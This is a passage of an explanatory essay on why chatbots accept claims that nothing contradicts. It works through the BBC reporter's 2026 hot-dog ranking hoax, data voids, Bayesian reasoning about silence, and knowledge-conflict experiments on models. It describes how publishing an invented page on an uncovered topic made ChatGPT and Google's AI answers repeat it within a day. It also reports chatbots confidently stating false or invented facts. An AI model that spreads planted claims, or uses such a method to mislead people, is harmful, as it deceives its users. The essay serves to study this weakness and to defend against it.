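# How AI systems treat claims that nothing contradicts

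## What an uncontested claim is, and how AI systems come to hold beliefs

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions using text that people wrote. They learn from some of it when the underlying language model is trained, and fetch some from the web when a user asks a question. That text often contains *uncontested* claims, which one source makes and no other source disputes. A claim may be uncontested because it is true and nobody has a reason to object, or because nobody has looked into it. A system that treats a lack of objections as evidence of truth will also accept false claims if the subject is obscure enough.

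Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested this in February 2026. He published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota championship that never took place. Some of the others on the list were real colleagues who had agreed to appear, and some he made up. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the page as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The claim appeared in both Google's Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, according to Newser's *It Was Frighteningly Easy to Make AI Believe a Hot Dog Lie* (2026). Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, but this is weak evidence of better judgement, because Claude may only have been slower to pick the page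 up, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes.

A second invented page, about traffic police who hula-hoop, had the same effect. When the interviewer for Scientific American typed in the question during the recording, the AI Overview named two of the officers, one in Portland and one in Miami, neither of whom exists. Similar tests have used more serious subjects, including an invented disease called bixonimania.

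Then Germain wrote about the hoax for the BBC, other outlets followed, and the web contained both the claim and its refutation. The answers changed, but unevenly. The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported that AI Overviews still repeated the ranking late on 23 February, although several articles had explained the ruse by then. Gizmodo, however, got an overview from Google stating that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT gave Gizmodo a list of hypothetical champions, headed by the journalist Kara Swisher. It mentioned Germain's title only when pressed for real information, and traced it to "a single misleading or humorous source". On 27 May, the host of On Point's radio broadcast *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* put the question to Google on air. The reply called the idea "a deliberate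 internet hoax" and cited Germain, who said in the same broadcast that the false answer had persisted for weeks.

There is not enough evidence to conclude that the systems corrected themselves because of the contradiction. Germain had contacted Google before his article came out, and he told On Point that the answer changed shortly afterwards, so someone at Google may have fixed this one answer by hand. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival page that named her instead, but the chatbot she hoped to sway kept naming Germain. He guessed in Scientific American that the BBC article and a few blog posts had raised his claim's standing in search. If he is right, the BBC article at first supported the claim, even though it called the claim untrue.

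Something similar had happened in 2024, when AI Overviews advised a user to mix glue into pizza cheese to stop it sliding off. After journalists ridiculed the answer, the feature gave it again, citing a Business Insider article about the fiasco, according to Fortune (2024). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and got misinformation both before and after it had written about them. A published refutation makes a claim contested, but it doesn't ensure that a chatbot will stop repeating the claim.

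Google responded formally on 15 May 2026 by clarifying that its spam rules also cover generated answers, as PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reported. Under Google's policy, attempts to manipulate AI responses now count as spam, and a site that makes them may rank lower or drop out of the results. The penalty is for the attempt to manipulate, whether or not any other source disputes what the page states. Germain told On Point that on the day of the update he found someone else using the same trick.

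### Training and retrieval

A claim can reach an answer by two routes. The first is training. A company gathers an enormous body of text and has the model predict the next word or fragment of a word. After each round of guesses, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, to make the text that actually followed a little more probable. The finished model can make many claims without consulting a document, although its weights contain no list of facts and no reliable record of which page made which claim. Researchers call the information stored in the weights *parametric memory*. It stops at the date when the company stopped collecting text, and it changes only when the company trains the model again.

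The second route is retrieval. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* explains that chatbots sometimes search the live web and build a response from what they find, instead of answering from memory. The system runs a search and places passages from some of the results in the model's input beside the user's question, so the model can draw on them when it writes its answer. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. A page can affect answers this way as soon as a search engine has indexed it.

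Germain's ranking reached the AI tools through retrieval. Landymore, in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, points out that the tools search for information their training data lack, and the training data had nothing on which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. The timing also fits retrieval, since a day is far too short for a company to train a model on new text and release it.

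How long an error lasts depends on how the system acquired it. A claim retrieved through search stops affecting answers once the page disappears from the results, whereas a claim in the weights stays until further training displaces it. Germain's hoax may also end up in the weights of future models, because companies that collect web text for training can pick up his page. They would probably also pick up the articles that debunk it.

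### What "belief" means here

Saying that a model believes a claim is shorthand for things researchers can measure, and it does not require the model to have a mind.

The first measure is probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can ask whether Germain won the championship, allow only "yes" or "no" as replies, and read off the probability of "yes". If a company does not reveal these probabilities, the researcher can ask the same question a hundred times and count the "yes" replies. The result depends on what else is in the input. P(*c* | *q*) is the probability the model assigns to claim *c* when the input contains only the question *q*, and P(*c* | *q*, *x*) is the probability when the input also contains document *x*. The difference between them is the document's effect. For the hot-dog ranking, P(*c* | *q*) was presumably close to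 zero, so nearly all of P(*c* | *q*, *x*) was due to the page.

The second measure is assertion, which is whether the system states the claim in its own voice when a user asks. A system that says "Germain is the champion" asserts the claim, while one that says "Germain's website ranks him first" only reports it. The third measure is action, since some AI systems now work as agents that carry out tasks for a user, such as shopping or booking. If someone told an agent to invite the best hot-dog-eating reporter to a charity contest and it wrote to Germain, it would have acted on the claim, regardless of how it might answer a direct question.

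A model can state a claim firmly even when it assigns the claim a modest probability. Germain complained on On Point that chatbots deliver wrong information with the same confidence as facts, so a firm tone tells a reader little about the probability the model assigns. Tests like his record only what the chatbot asserts, so they cannot show whether Gemini gave his championship a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. The two cases would call for different remedies, because only at 0.55 would the model have substantial doubt that its answer left out.

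### Contested and uncontested claims

Whether a claim is contested depends on which texts we count. A system's *source set* for a question is the text it trained on plus any documents it retrieves. For a claim *c*, let *a* be the number of items in the source set that assert *c*, and *b* the number that contradict it. If *a* ≥ 1, the claim is uncontested when *b* = 0 and contested when *b* ≥ 1. If *a* = 0 and the system still asserts the claim, it has either inferred the claim or made it up, as ChatGPT did with Kara Swisher's hypothetical title.

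A claim can therefore be contested for one chatbot and uncontested for another at the same time. Suppose that in March 2026 one system's search returned both Germain's page and the BBC article refuting it, while another's returned only his page. Only the first system would have the refutation to work with. A contradiction also doesn't have to be a deliberate rebuttal, or even true. Notopoulos's page contradicted Germain's, and both described contests that never happened.

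When a chatbot retrieves a document, a contradiction can come from the model's own memory or from another document in the results. That gives four situations:

| | No other document contradicts the claim | Another document contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's memory does not contradict it** | Germain's ranking on its first day online | The same ranking, with the BBC article also in the results |
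| **The model's memory contradicts it** | Advice to eat one small rock a day, from the only page in the results | Advice to put glue on pizza, with an article mocking it also in the results |

AI Overviews gave the rock and glue advice after its 2024 launch. Any large model's training text makes clear that people should eat neither, so the system had a contradiction available and failed to use it. On the first day of the hot-dog test, no contradiction was available. Only the top left cell holds uncontested claims, and even a claim there counts as contested if the model trained on a document that contradicts it but can't recall that document. In that case, the contradiction does nothing to protect the answer.

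A claim is uncontested when nothing in a set of texts contradicts it, whether or not it is true. Germain's ranking was uncontested but false, while the opening hours on a village library's website are usually uncontested and right. True claims can also be contradicted. The South Dakota championship never took place, but Germain's own page contradicts that.

Unlike an uncontested claim, which needs only one source, a consensus needs many, and it means most when they reached their view separately. In Scientific American, Germain gives the example of a question about Plato's main ideas, where "there's a million sources and they all say the same thing". A consensus can also survive being contested, as the one about the Earth's shape does despite the websites that call it flat.

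An uncontested claim may also have been checked. Someone may have found it correct and seen no reason to write about it, or found it wrong and kept quiet. A claim can also be contested without being checked, as when Notopoulos contradicted Germain's page without investigating anything. How strongly a lack of contradiction supports a claim depends on *coverage*, the chance that something in the source set would contradict a false claim on the topic. For claims about hot-dog-eating reporters, that chance was close to zero.

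### Data voids

Search engines had this problem before chatbots did. In 2016 Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and the researcher danah boyd were watching conspiracy theorists and supplement sellers take over search terms that few other people used. Golebiewski named the phenomenon "data voids", as boyd recalls in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies the name to any search term for which there is little or no relevant material, or for which the material is "deeply problematic". These voids lie in the long tail of searches between "basketball", which returns a near-endless supply of pages, and a random string of letters, which returns none.

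Their clearest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Hardly anyone searched for the name. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page was mostly entries that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Golebiewski and boyd judged that a newcomer could get a site onto that page relatively easily, and users looked past the first page in fewer than 3% of Bing queries.

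Other voids open suddenly. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, also in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. In the first hours, before reporters had established much, people with an agenda spread the claim that the gunman belonged to Antifa, the loose left-wing movement. Newsweek ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but the search page cut off the attribution. VICE and the fact-checking site Snopes then published denials. Golebiewski and boyd observed that even a headline written to negate a rumour can help spread it. Germain gave a similar explanation for why his title persisted after it was exposed.

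The term "data void" describes a topic, while "uncontested" describes a single claim. Claims in a data void often go uncontested, because a topic with little reliable material has few pages that could contradict anything. But an invented detail about a famous person may also go unchallenged, even though thousands of good pages discuss that person. A void can also hold two fabrications that contradict each other, as the hot-dog topic did once Notopoulos joined in. The term "data void" has since been applied to chatbots. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes some of their references to Kremlin-linked websites to gaps in credible information.

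Golebiewski and boyd argued that deleting bad pages does not close a data void, because new bad pages can appear in the same gap unless someone supplies better material. Search engines did at least show users whose page they were about to read, and a man who names himself champion on his own website invites suspicion. A chatbot's answer reduces that cue to a small link or omits it. According to Data & Society, search engines of that period never told users that "there is not enough information here". The overview that Gizmodo saw after the hoax came close to saying this, but it also concluded from the lack of information that no such journalists existed.

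## When the absence of contradiction is evidence

Suppose a chatbot finds one page that answers a question and nothing that disputes it. The argument that false beliefs get in most easily at this point has five premises:

1. Contradiction is the main thing that makes language models doubt a claim.
2. Without a contradiction, models accept a single source with too little regard to its quality.
3. Models' confidence falls too little on topics where coverage is thin.
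4. Where coverage is thin, silence is weak evidence that a claim is true.
5. Topics with thin coverage are common, and anyone who wants a false claim believed can choose one.

If all five hold, a model is most likely to accept a false claim when nothing contradicts it. Most uncontested claims may still be true, and models may still reject many false ones.

Premises 1 to 3 describe how models behave, so they need to be tested by experiment. Premise 4 is about probability and doesn't depend on how models behave. The argument fails without it, because if the absence of contradiction were strong evidence on every topic, a model that believed whatever nobody disputed would be reasoning well.

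### "I would have heard about it by now"

People often dismiss a claim because nobody they rely on has reported it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg discusses this reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) and in an article for the Illinois Times. In the article, he points out that everyone would know if the Eiffel Tower had collapsed, so the lack of news is good evidence that it still stands. But a friend of his used the same reasoning to deny that extreme poverty had fallen a great deal over two decades, when it had fallen and the news had barely mentioned it.

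*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists Goldberg's five conditions for relying on silence. Some source must follow the subject. It must reliably find out and report what happens, and it must have had enough time to do so. It must have reported nothing. And any report it made would have to have reached the person relying on its silence.

Thomas Germain's page about hot-dog-eating reporters met few of these conditions on its first day online. Nobody followed the subject, so nobody was reliably reporting on it, and a day would have left little time to respond anyway. Nothing contradicted the page, and a chatbot that found it so quickly would probably have found a rebuttal too. A system that only checks for contradictions tests one of the five conditions.

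Goldberg's reasoning leads people to reject claims that nobody reports. To accept a claim because nobody disputes it, they need to reason that if it were false, someone would have contradicted it by now. Pedersen and Kallestrup show when such a step is sound. Suppose that, for most propositions on a subject, a person gets evidence from a source if and only if the proposition is true. Then a lack of good evidence for a proposition on that subject is good evidence against it. When the proposition is that a claim is false, a lack of good evidence for it supports believing the claim, but only on subjects where people reliably refute false claims.

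Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, adapts Goldberg's idea to objections against scientific claims. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argued that laypeople may trust experts only if they see the experts answer even poor objections. Levy replies that someone who can't judge an objection can't judge the answer to it either. Levy argues that laypeople can instead reason that a good objection would have had a proper response by now, and that they would have heard if it had changed expert opinion.

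Levy accepts that this fails for fine detail and for obscure subjects. His first example is a video that argues that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees, when the accepted range is 2.5 to 4. His second redates the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini by several centuries. Newspapers would be unlikely to report either change, so a layperson couldn't dismiss either claim on the ground that they would have heard about it.

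Levy thinks the limitation matters little, since coverage still protects the broad outlines of the beliefs that public policy rests on. That is fair for the laypeople he has in mind, but less so for chatbots, whose users also ask about small firms, minor ailments and people they are about to meet. He also concedes that good and bad coverage can look the same to the person relying on it. Someone who dismisses bad objections to good science may have no better grounds for doing so than someone who dismisses good objections to bad science. A chatbot that counts contradictions has the same difficulty, because the count is zero both for a claim that many people have checked and for one that nobody has read. It needs a separate estimate of how likely people were to object.

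Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats Goldberg's account as a special case of Douglas Walton's theory of argument, in which the norms of debate determine when an argument is closed. Coverage is a marginal case because it involves so little debate. An uncontested claim usually has no argument behind it, so the absence of contradiction is evidence only to the extent that people would have written objections if the claim were false.

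### The likelihood ratio of silence

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, despite the well-known saying. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) proves this with examples such as a bear near a cabin. If tracks in the snow are more probable when a bear has visited than when none has, then looking for tracks and finding none must lower the probability of a visit, though the proof doesn't establish by how much. Likewise, if a contradiction is more probable when a claim is false than when it is true, then looking for one and finding none must lower the probability that the claim is false.

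The size of the effect follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let *T* mean that the claim is true, *F* that it is false, and *S* that nothing in the source set contradicts it. In terms of odds, the theorem states:

P(*T* | *S*) / P(*F* | *S*) = [P(*T*) / P(*F*)] × [P(*S* | *T*) / P(*S* | *F*)]

The first bracket holds the odds before anyone considers the silence, though after a source has made the claim. The second holds the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how far the silence should move those odds. Coverage, *c*, is the chance that a false claim would be contradicted, so a false claim goes uncontested with probability 1 − *c*. True claims sometimes attract contradictions too, through error or malice. If *e* is the chance of that, a true claim goes uncontested with probability 1 − *e*. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore

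(1 − *e*) / (1 − *c*)

Take 1,000 claims on a topic, half of them true, and let *e* be 0.02. Ten of the 500 true claims attract a contradiction and 490 do not. How many false claims are left standing beside those 490 depends on coverage:

| Coverage (*c*) | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.50 | False claims among the uncontested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 475 of 965 |
| 0.20 | 1.23 | 0.55 | 400 of 890 |
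| 0.50 | 1.96 | 0.66 | 250 of 740 |
| 0.90 | 9.8 | 0.91 | 50 of 540 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 0.99 | 5 of 495 |

When coverage is 0.9, the absence of contradiction is strong evidence and should raise an undecided reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 91%. When coverage is 0.05, it should raise that confidence only to 51%.

A reader who learned on well-covered topics that uncontested claims are usually true might apply the ratio of 9.8 everywhere. On the topic with a coverage of 0.05, this reader would be 91% sure of every uncontested claim and would expect about 89 of the 965 to be false, when 475 are. The mistake also makes implausible claims seem likely. A claim that the reader first thought 20% likely should rise only to about 21%, but the wrong ratio raises it to 71%.

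An examiner who tested the reader only on well-covered topics would not detect the mistake, because 9.8 is the right ratio there and the reader's confidence would match the results. People do make this mistake. Goldberg notes in his newspaper essay that many readers still assume a level of local news coverage that disappeared when local outlets closed. They still treat silence about the town prison as a sign that all is well there.

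Silence supports a claim only to the extent that coverage exceeds *e*. If a company's press office denies every accusation, its denials don't help separate true accusations from false ones. When *c* and *e* are equal, the ratio is 1 and silence is no evidence. In Stephens's version, a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, so clean snow is no evidence about bears either way. If *e* is larger than *c*, silence counts against a claim. This could happen on a subject where an organised group attacks accurate statements and nobody corrects inaccurate ones.

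The ratio is also 1 when nobody looks. Someone who never checks the snow will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. Stephens applies the same point to drugs. If researchers have not looked for a drug's side effects, the lack of reports is not even slight evidence that the drug is safe.

Brewer takes a different view in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* Scientists who study the deep past often appeal to missing evidence even when they hardly expected to find any, and Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. A chatbot could usefully treat silence on an obscure topic the same way, as a prompt to search again in other words or another language, but the silence gives it no reason to be more confident before that search.

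### What coverage depends on

Historians call it an *argument from silence* when someone concludes that an event didn't happen because a writer who should have mentioned it did not. In 2014, the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed a way to measure the strength of such arguments, which Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* applies to a Victorian dispute about the Gospels. McGrew's method uses three probabilities: that the author noticed the event if it happened, that he wrote it down if he noticed it, and that the record survived and is known to historians if he wrote it down. Multiplying them gives the approximate chance that a real event would have left a known record.

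The product of the three probabilities falls quickly as each one drops. Milstead works through two cases, both starting from even odds that the event happened. If each probability is 0.9, silence raises the chance that the event did not happen to 0.79. If each is 0.67, silence raises that chance to less than 0.6, even though each step is still more likely than not to succeed.

Coverage likewise depends on three steps. Someone who knows better must come across the false claim, they must publish a correction, and the correction must end up in the system's training text or search results. Goldberg lists similar assumptions for news: the facts are easy to observe, competent reporters succeed in publishing them, and the reader would come across the report. For coverage to reach 0.9, each step needs a probability of about 0.97. Few subjects outside major news and the core of the sciences are likely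 to reach that level.

The middle step, publishing a correction, is the easiest to overlook, because people who notice an error often say nothing. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, criticises philosophers who derive a duty to object from the way cooperative conversations work. In her view, they describe an ideal world and ignore actual conditions, especially those of systematically marginalised people. If the people best placed to correct a claim have reason to keep quiet, coverage is lower than one would expect from the number of knowledgeable readers. People also keep quiet for more ordinary reasons. A technology journalist who came across Germain's ranking, for example, would have had little reason to publish a denial.

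In the dispute that Milstead examines, one writer's silence is inferred from another's. Walter Richard Cassels argued in the 1870s that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Most of Papias's writing is lost, so Cassels relied on the later church historian Eusebius, who quoted Papias and did not report any mention of those Gospels. The argument assumes that Papias would have noticed, recorded and passed down the Gospels' standing, and that Eusebius would have done the same with what Papias wrote. If each of these six steps has a probability of 0.95, the silence raises the probability of Cassels's conclusion from 0.5 to about 0.79. If each has a probability of 0.6, the conclusion hardly moves from 0.5. A chatbot faces the same problem when it relies on a summary, such as an encyclopedia entry, that mentions no objections. Objections may exist in texts that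 the summary's author never read or chose to leave out.

Coverage also changes with time, as Goldberg's condition about a sufficient interval implies. Suppose that each day there is a one in ten chance that someone refutes a false claim. Coverage is then 0.1 after one day and 0.96 after thirty. If *e* stays at 0.02, the likelihood ratio rises from 1.09 to about 23 over the month, so an uncontested page that is a month old deserves far more trust than one that appeared yesterday. But waiting does not help on a subject that nobody watches. Refutations of Germain's claim appeared within weeks because he exposed it himself, and a hoaxer who kept quiet might have gone uncontradicted for years.

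Nobody can measure these probabilities exactly. John Lange argued in a 1966 article, which Milstead quotes, that a historical event may be the only one of its kind, so there is no record of similar cases from which to estimate a frequency. He concluded that historians must go on relying on their hunches. For topics with little coverage, a hunch may be good enough. Whether coverage is 0.05 or 0.2, the ratio lies between 1.03 and 1.23, so silence is weak evidence in both cases. The serious error is to mistake such a topic for one where coverage is 0.9.

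### Default trust and its critics

The main objection to this argument is that most obscure uncontested claims are true. People who write about a village's history or a library's opening hours usually know the facts and gain nothing by getting them wrong. Suppose that 95% of the claims on some thinly covered topic are true. A system that accepted none of them would miss nineteen true claims for every false one it avoided. It should instead give each claim a probability of about 0.95. Whether that is high enough to assert the claim to a user depends on the threshold for assertion.

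Several philosophers have defended this kind of trust. They hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is some reason to think it false or unlikely, and that the hearer doesn't first need evidence that the speaker is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces this view at least as far back as Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century. Reid thought that trust in testimony has the same standing as trust in the senses. In his view, people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and they have some sense of when not to believe them.

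C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge are among the view's modern defenders. Coady argued that nobody could justify trusting testimony by checking it. A person would have to confirm a great many reports about history, medicine and biology at first hand, which nobody has time to do. Checking one person's word against another's still relies on testimony. This applies especially to language models, since nearly everything a model could check a page against is text that other people wrote.

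The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker takes the opposite side in *Against Gullibility*. She attacks the thesis that, barring special circumstances, a hearer has "the epistemic right to assume, without evidence, that the speaker is trustworthy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she objects that this would permit readers to believe a random blogger whenever they had no reason for doubt. She requires positive reasons to think that the particular speaker is reliable on the particular occasion, but exempts young children, who have not lived long enough to have such reasons. *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals* calls positions like hers conservative and positions like Reid's liberal.

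Critics of Fricker's view describe a traveller who asks a stranger in a foreign country the way to a hotel. The traveller knows nothing about the stranger but still seems entitled to believe the answer. Some of Fricker's allies reply that the setting gives the traveller a reason to believe it, even if the traveller knows little about the person. The critics also cite psychological research suggesting that people are poor at spotting false testimony, so they may not be able to do the monitoring Fricker asks for. Defenders of default trust, in turn, have to explain why the random blogger does not deserve belief.

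Coverage helps to explain the difference between the traveller and the blogger's reader. Default trust lapses when the hearer has a reason for doubt, so the absence of such a reason has to count as evidence. It does on a well-covered topic, where a false claim would probably have given the hearer a reason for doubt, but on a thinly covered topic the hearer would have found none even if the claim were false. Some defenders of default trust require the hearer to stay alert for signs of error, but alertness helps little when no one has published any.

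Premise 4 is compatible with Reid's position because it concerns only what silence adds. In the example where 95% of claims are true, silence at a coverage of 0.05 raises belief from 0.950 to 0.951. Nearly all the justification comes from the *base rate*, the share of such claims that are true. Default trust on obscure topics is therefore reasonable as long as the base rate stays high.

### When someone chooses the topic

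The stranger whom the traveller asked about the hotel did not choose the question. He could not have known it was coming, and he had no time to arrange for other passers-by to stay silent. But Germain chose his question because nobody else had answered it. A base rate drawn from people who happen to write about obscure subjects does not apply to someone who picks one in order to deceive.

The effect is simple to calculate. Suppose that honest writers on a topic are right 95% of the time, and that a share *s* of all the claims on it are false ones that somebody planted. The base rate of truth is then 0.95 × (1 − *s*). With *e* still at 0.02, belief in an uncontested claim should be:

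| Share of claims that are planted | Base rate of truth | Belief where coverage is 0.05 | Belief where coverage is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

Where coverage is good, the absence of contradiction offsets most of the damage from planted claims, because other people refute nine in ten of them. Where coverage is thin, belief should fall almost exactly as far as the base rate of true claims does. If half the claims there were planted, a system that still gave each one a 0.95 probability of being true would be wrong about half the time.

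The table treats the planted share and the coverage as independent, but people who plant claims have reason to choose topics with low coverage. False claims will therefore be concentrated where the absence of contradiction is the weakest evidence. They may be rare across all obscure topics but common on questions where someone can profit from a false answer, such as which clinic is best or whether a supplement works. Nobody gains much by publishing false opening hours for a village library. Averaging over both kinds of question would understate the risk for the clinic's page and overstate it for the library's.

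The base rate can also change because systems rely on it. When few chatbots searched the web, a false page on a topic nobody else had covered reached few people, so there was little reason to write one. If chatbots repeat such pages to many users, people have more reason to write them, and earlier estimates of the share of claims that are true will be too high. Fricker's demand for positive reasons makes more sense here than for directions to a hotel. Systems can still trust claims by default in a narrower way, by checking who would benefit from a claim before applying the base rate for honest writers. Germain's page fails that check because he ranked himself first.

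The two remedies proposed for data voids affect different parts of the calculation. Google's rule against manipulating AI answers, if it works, lowers the share of planted claims. Golebiewski and boyd's proposal to fill voids with better material raises coverage, provided that the new material contradicts the false claims. On a topic where half the claims are planted and coverage is 0.05, cutting the planted share to a quarter would raise the proper level of belief in an uncontested claim from 0.48 to 0.72. Raising coverage to 0.5 instead would bring it to 0.64, and coverage would have to reach about 0.9 to bring it to 0.90.

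## Claims that conflict with what the model already knows

Premise 1 holds that language models doubt a claim mainly when something contradicts it. If so, models should reject false documents that contradict what they know and accept them mainly on subjects they don't know. A model trained on thousands of texts about the First World War has grounds to doubt a page that names the wrong enemy, but no model had such grounds to doubt Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking. Researchers have tested this prediction repeatedly since 2021, and models have often accepted both kinds of false document.

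### The standard experiment

Researchers first ask a model a question with no documents in its input and record the answer. They then take a passage that answers the question, replace the right answer with a wrong one, and give the model the altered passage with the same question. They count how often the model switches to the wrong answer. For example, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. A model that still answers "Germany" has kept to its memory, while one that answers "Taiwan" has adopted the false claim in the passage. Some models give a third answer.

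The experiment compares P(*c* | *q*) with P(*c* | *q*, *x*), where *c* is the false claim and *x* is the altered passage. If memory acts as a contradicting source, P(*c* | *q*, *x*) should stay low whenever the model has learned the right answer.

If the model's first answer was only a guess, the passage had little knowledge to conflict with, so careful researchers keep only the questions that the model gets right. The prompt also often doesn't specify whether the user wants the true answer or the passage's answer. A pupil who has just read the altered passage in a comprehension test might write "Taiwan" without believing it. A high switch rate therefore shows what the model asserts, but does not prove that the model would vouch for the claim.

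### Stubborn and receptive models

Longpre and colleagues tested versions of T5, a Google language model, that they had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They used questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and measured stubbornness with a *memorisation ratio*:

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the model gave the original answer despite the alteration, and *p*ₛ is the share in which it gave the substitute. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the model's training set. It was only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in that set, so the model rarely gave the original answer over the substitute on those questions. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest.

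Longpre and colleagues regarded this tendency as a fault, because a model that ignores its documents cannot keep up when facts change. They added altered passages to the training data, and the ratio on training questions fell to 2.6%. This change improves a system whose documents are trustworthy and newer than its training, but it removes a safeguard from a system that reads arbitrary web pages.

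Xie and colleagues reached a different result in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024). Instead of swapping one name in a passage, they had a language model write a whole passage supporting the false answer. A swap may be noticeable because the rest of the passage still describes the original. Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models followed the written passage about 96% of the time when it was the only document. When the input also included a passage that agreed with the model's memory, the same models tended to follow that one instead.

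*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) attributes the models' earlier resistance to conflicting passages to crude substitutions. These probably explain part of it, since human graders found 84% of Longpre's swapped passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. But Xie and colleagues also tested different models, so the wording of the passages may not explain the whole difference.

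### ClashEval

Those experiments made a document either true or false. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, varied how false it was. They collected over 1,200 questions in six sets, each with a passage that held the answer, and altered the answers by degrees:

| Question set | Questions | How they altered the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 249 | Multiplied it by ten factors from 0.1 to 10 |
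| News | 238 | Same ten factors |
| Sports records | 191 | Same ten factors |
| Dates from Wikipedia | 200 | Moved it by up to 100 years in either direction |
| Names | 200 | Slight, significant and comical changes |
| Locations | 200 | Slight, significant and comical changes |

The name Bob Green became Rob Greene in the slight change, Bilgorn Grevalle in the significant one and Blob Lawnface in the comical one. Wu and colleagues also included cases in which the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong. Testing whether a model can tell good documents from bad requires both kinds of case, because a model that ignored every document would resist all the false ones.

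| Model | Adopted a false document when its memory was right | Kept its right answer | Adopted a true document when its memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% |

Every model followed true documents more often than false ones. The gap was 59 points for Claude Opus and 29 for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o ranked higher on general ability at the time, so the more capable model was not better at using what it knew.

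Models were less likely to adopt a claim the more it had been altered, so small errors were the most likely to be accepted. This supports premise 1 less than it seems to, because models may have rejected the wildest figures as absurd without recalling the particular fact. A reader who has never heard of the 100-metre record still knows that nobody runs the distance in one second. Judging general plausibility could also protect models against some claims that nothing in the source set directly contradicts.

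The evidence on confidence bears more directly on memory. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the words of its answer without a document, using models whose probabilities were available. The more confident a model was, the less often it adopted the document's answer. The fitted slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject. Extending those lines from no confidence to complete confidence gives a drop in adoption of 10 to 45 percentage points, so confident memory helped on every subject, but very little on some.

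The probabilities also contained useful information that was missing from the answers. Wu and colleagues compared a model's confidence with and without the document, adjusted for the general rise in confidence that documents cause, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also kept a wrong answer from memory in 8.5% of the relevant cases, up from 2.1%.

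### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Du and colleagues proposed a general way to measure these effects in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024). The *persuasion score* of a document measures how far it moves the model's probabilities over all possible answers *a*:

persuasion(*x*, *q*) = Σₐ P(*a* | *q*, *x*) × log₂ [P(*a* | *q*, *x*) / P(*a* | *q*)]

The persuasion score is zero if the document changes nothing. If a document raises a model's probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.99 on an unfamiliar question, the score is about 0.92 bits. If the same document raises it only from 0.01 to 0.10 on a familiar question, the score is about 0.21 bits. The *susceptibility score* of an entity (a person, place or thing) is the average persuasion score over many documents about it. Du and colleagues found that susceptibility was lower for entities that probably appeared often in a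 model's training data, as premise 1 predicts.

Jeripity Venkata looked for the same pattern in newer models, using 450 questions that mostly asked who directed, wrote or otherwise made a work. He sorted them by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. One false sentence served as the document, such as a statement that David Nutter directed *Supercock*, an obscure film by Gus Trikonis. Each model met the false sentence in three situations. In the first, it saw only the sentence and the question. In the second, it had already answered the question in an earlier turn of the conversation. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the share of false sentences that each model adopted, for the most obscure third of subjects and then the most famous:

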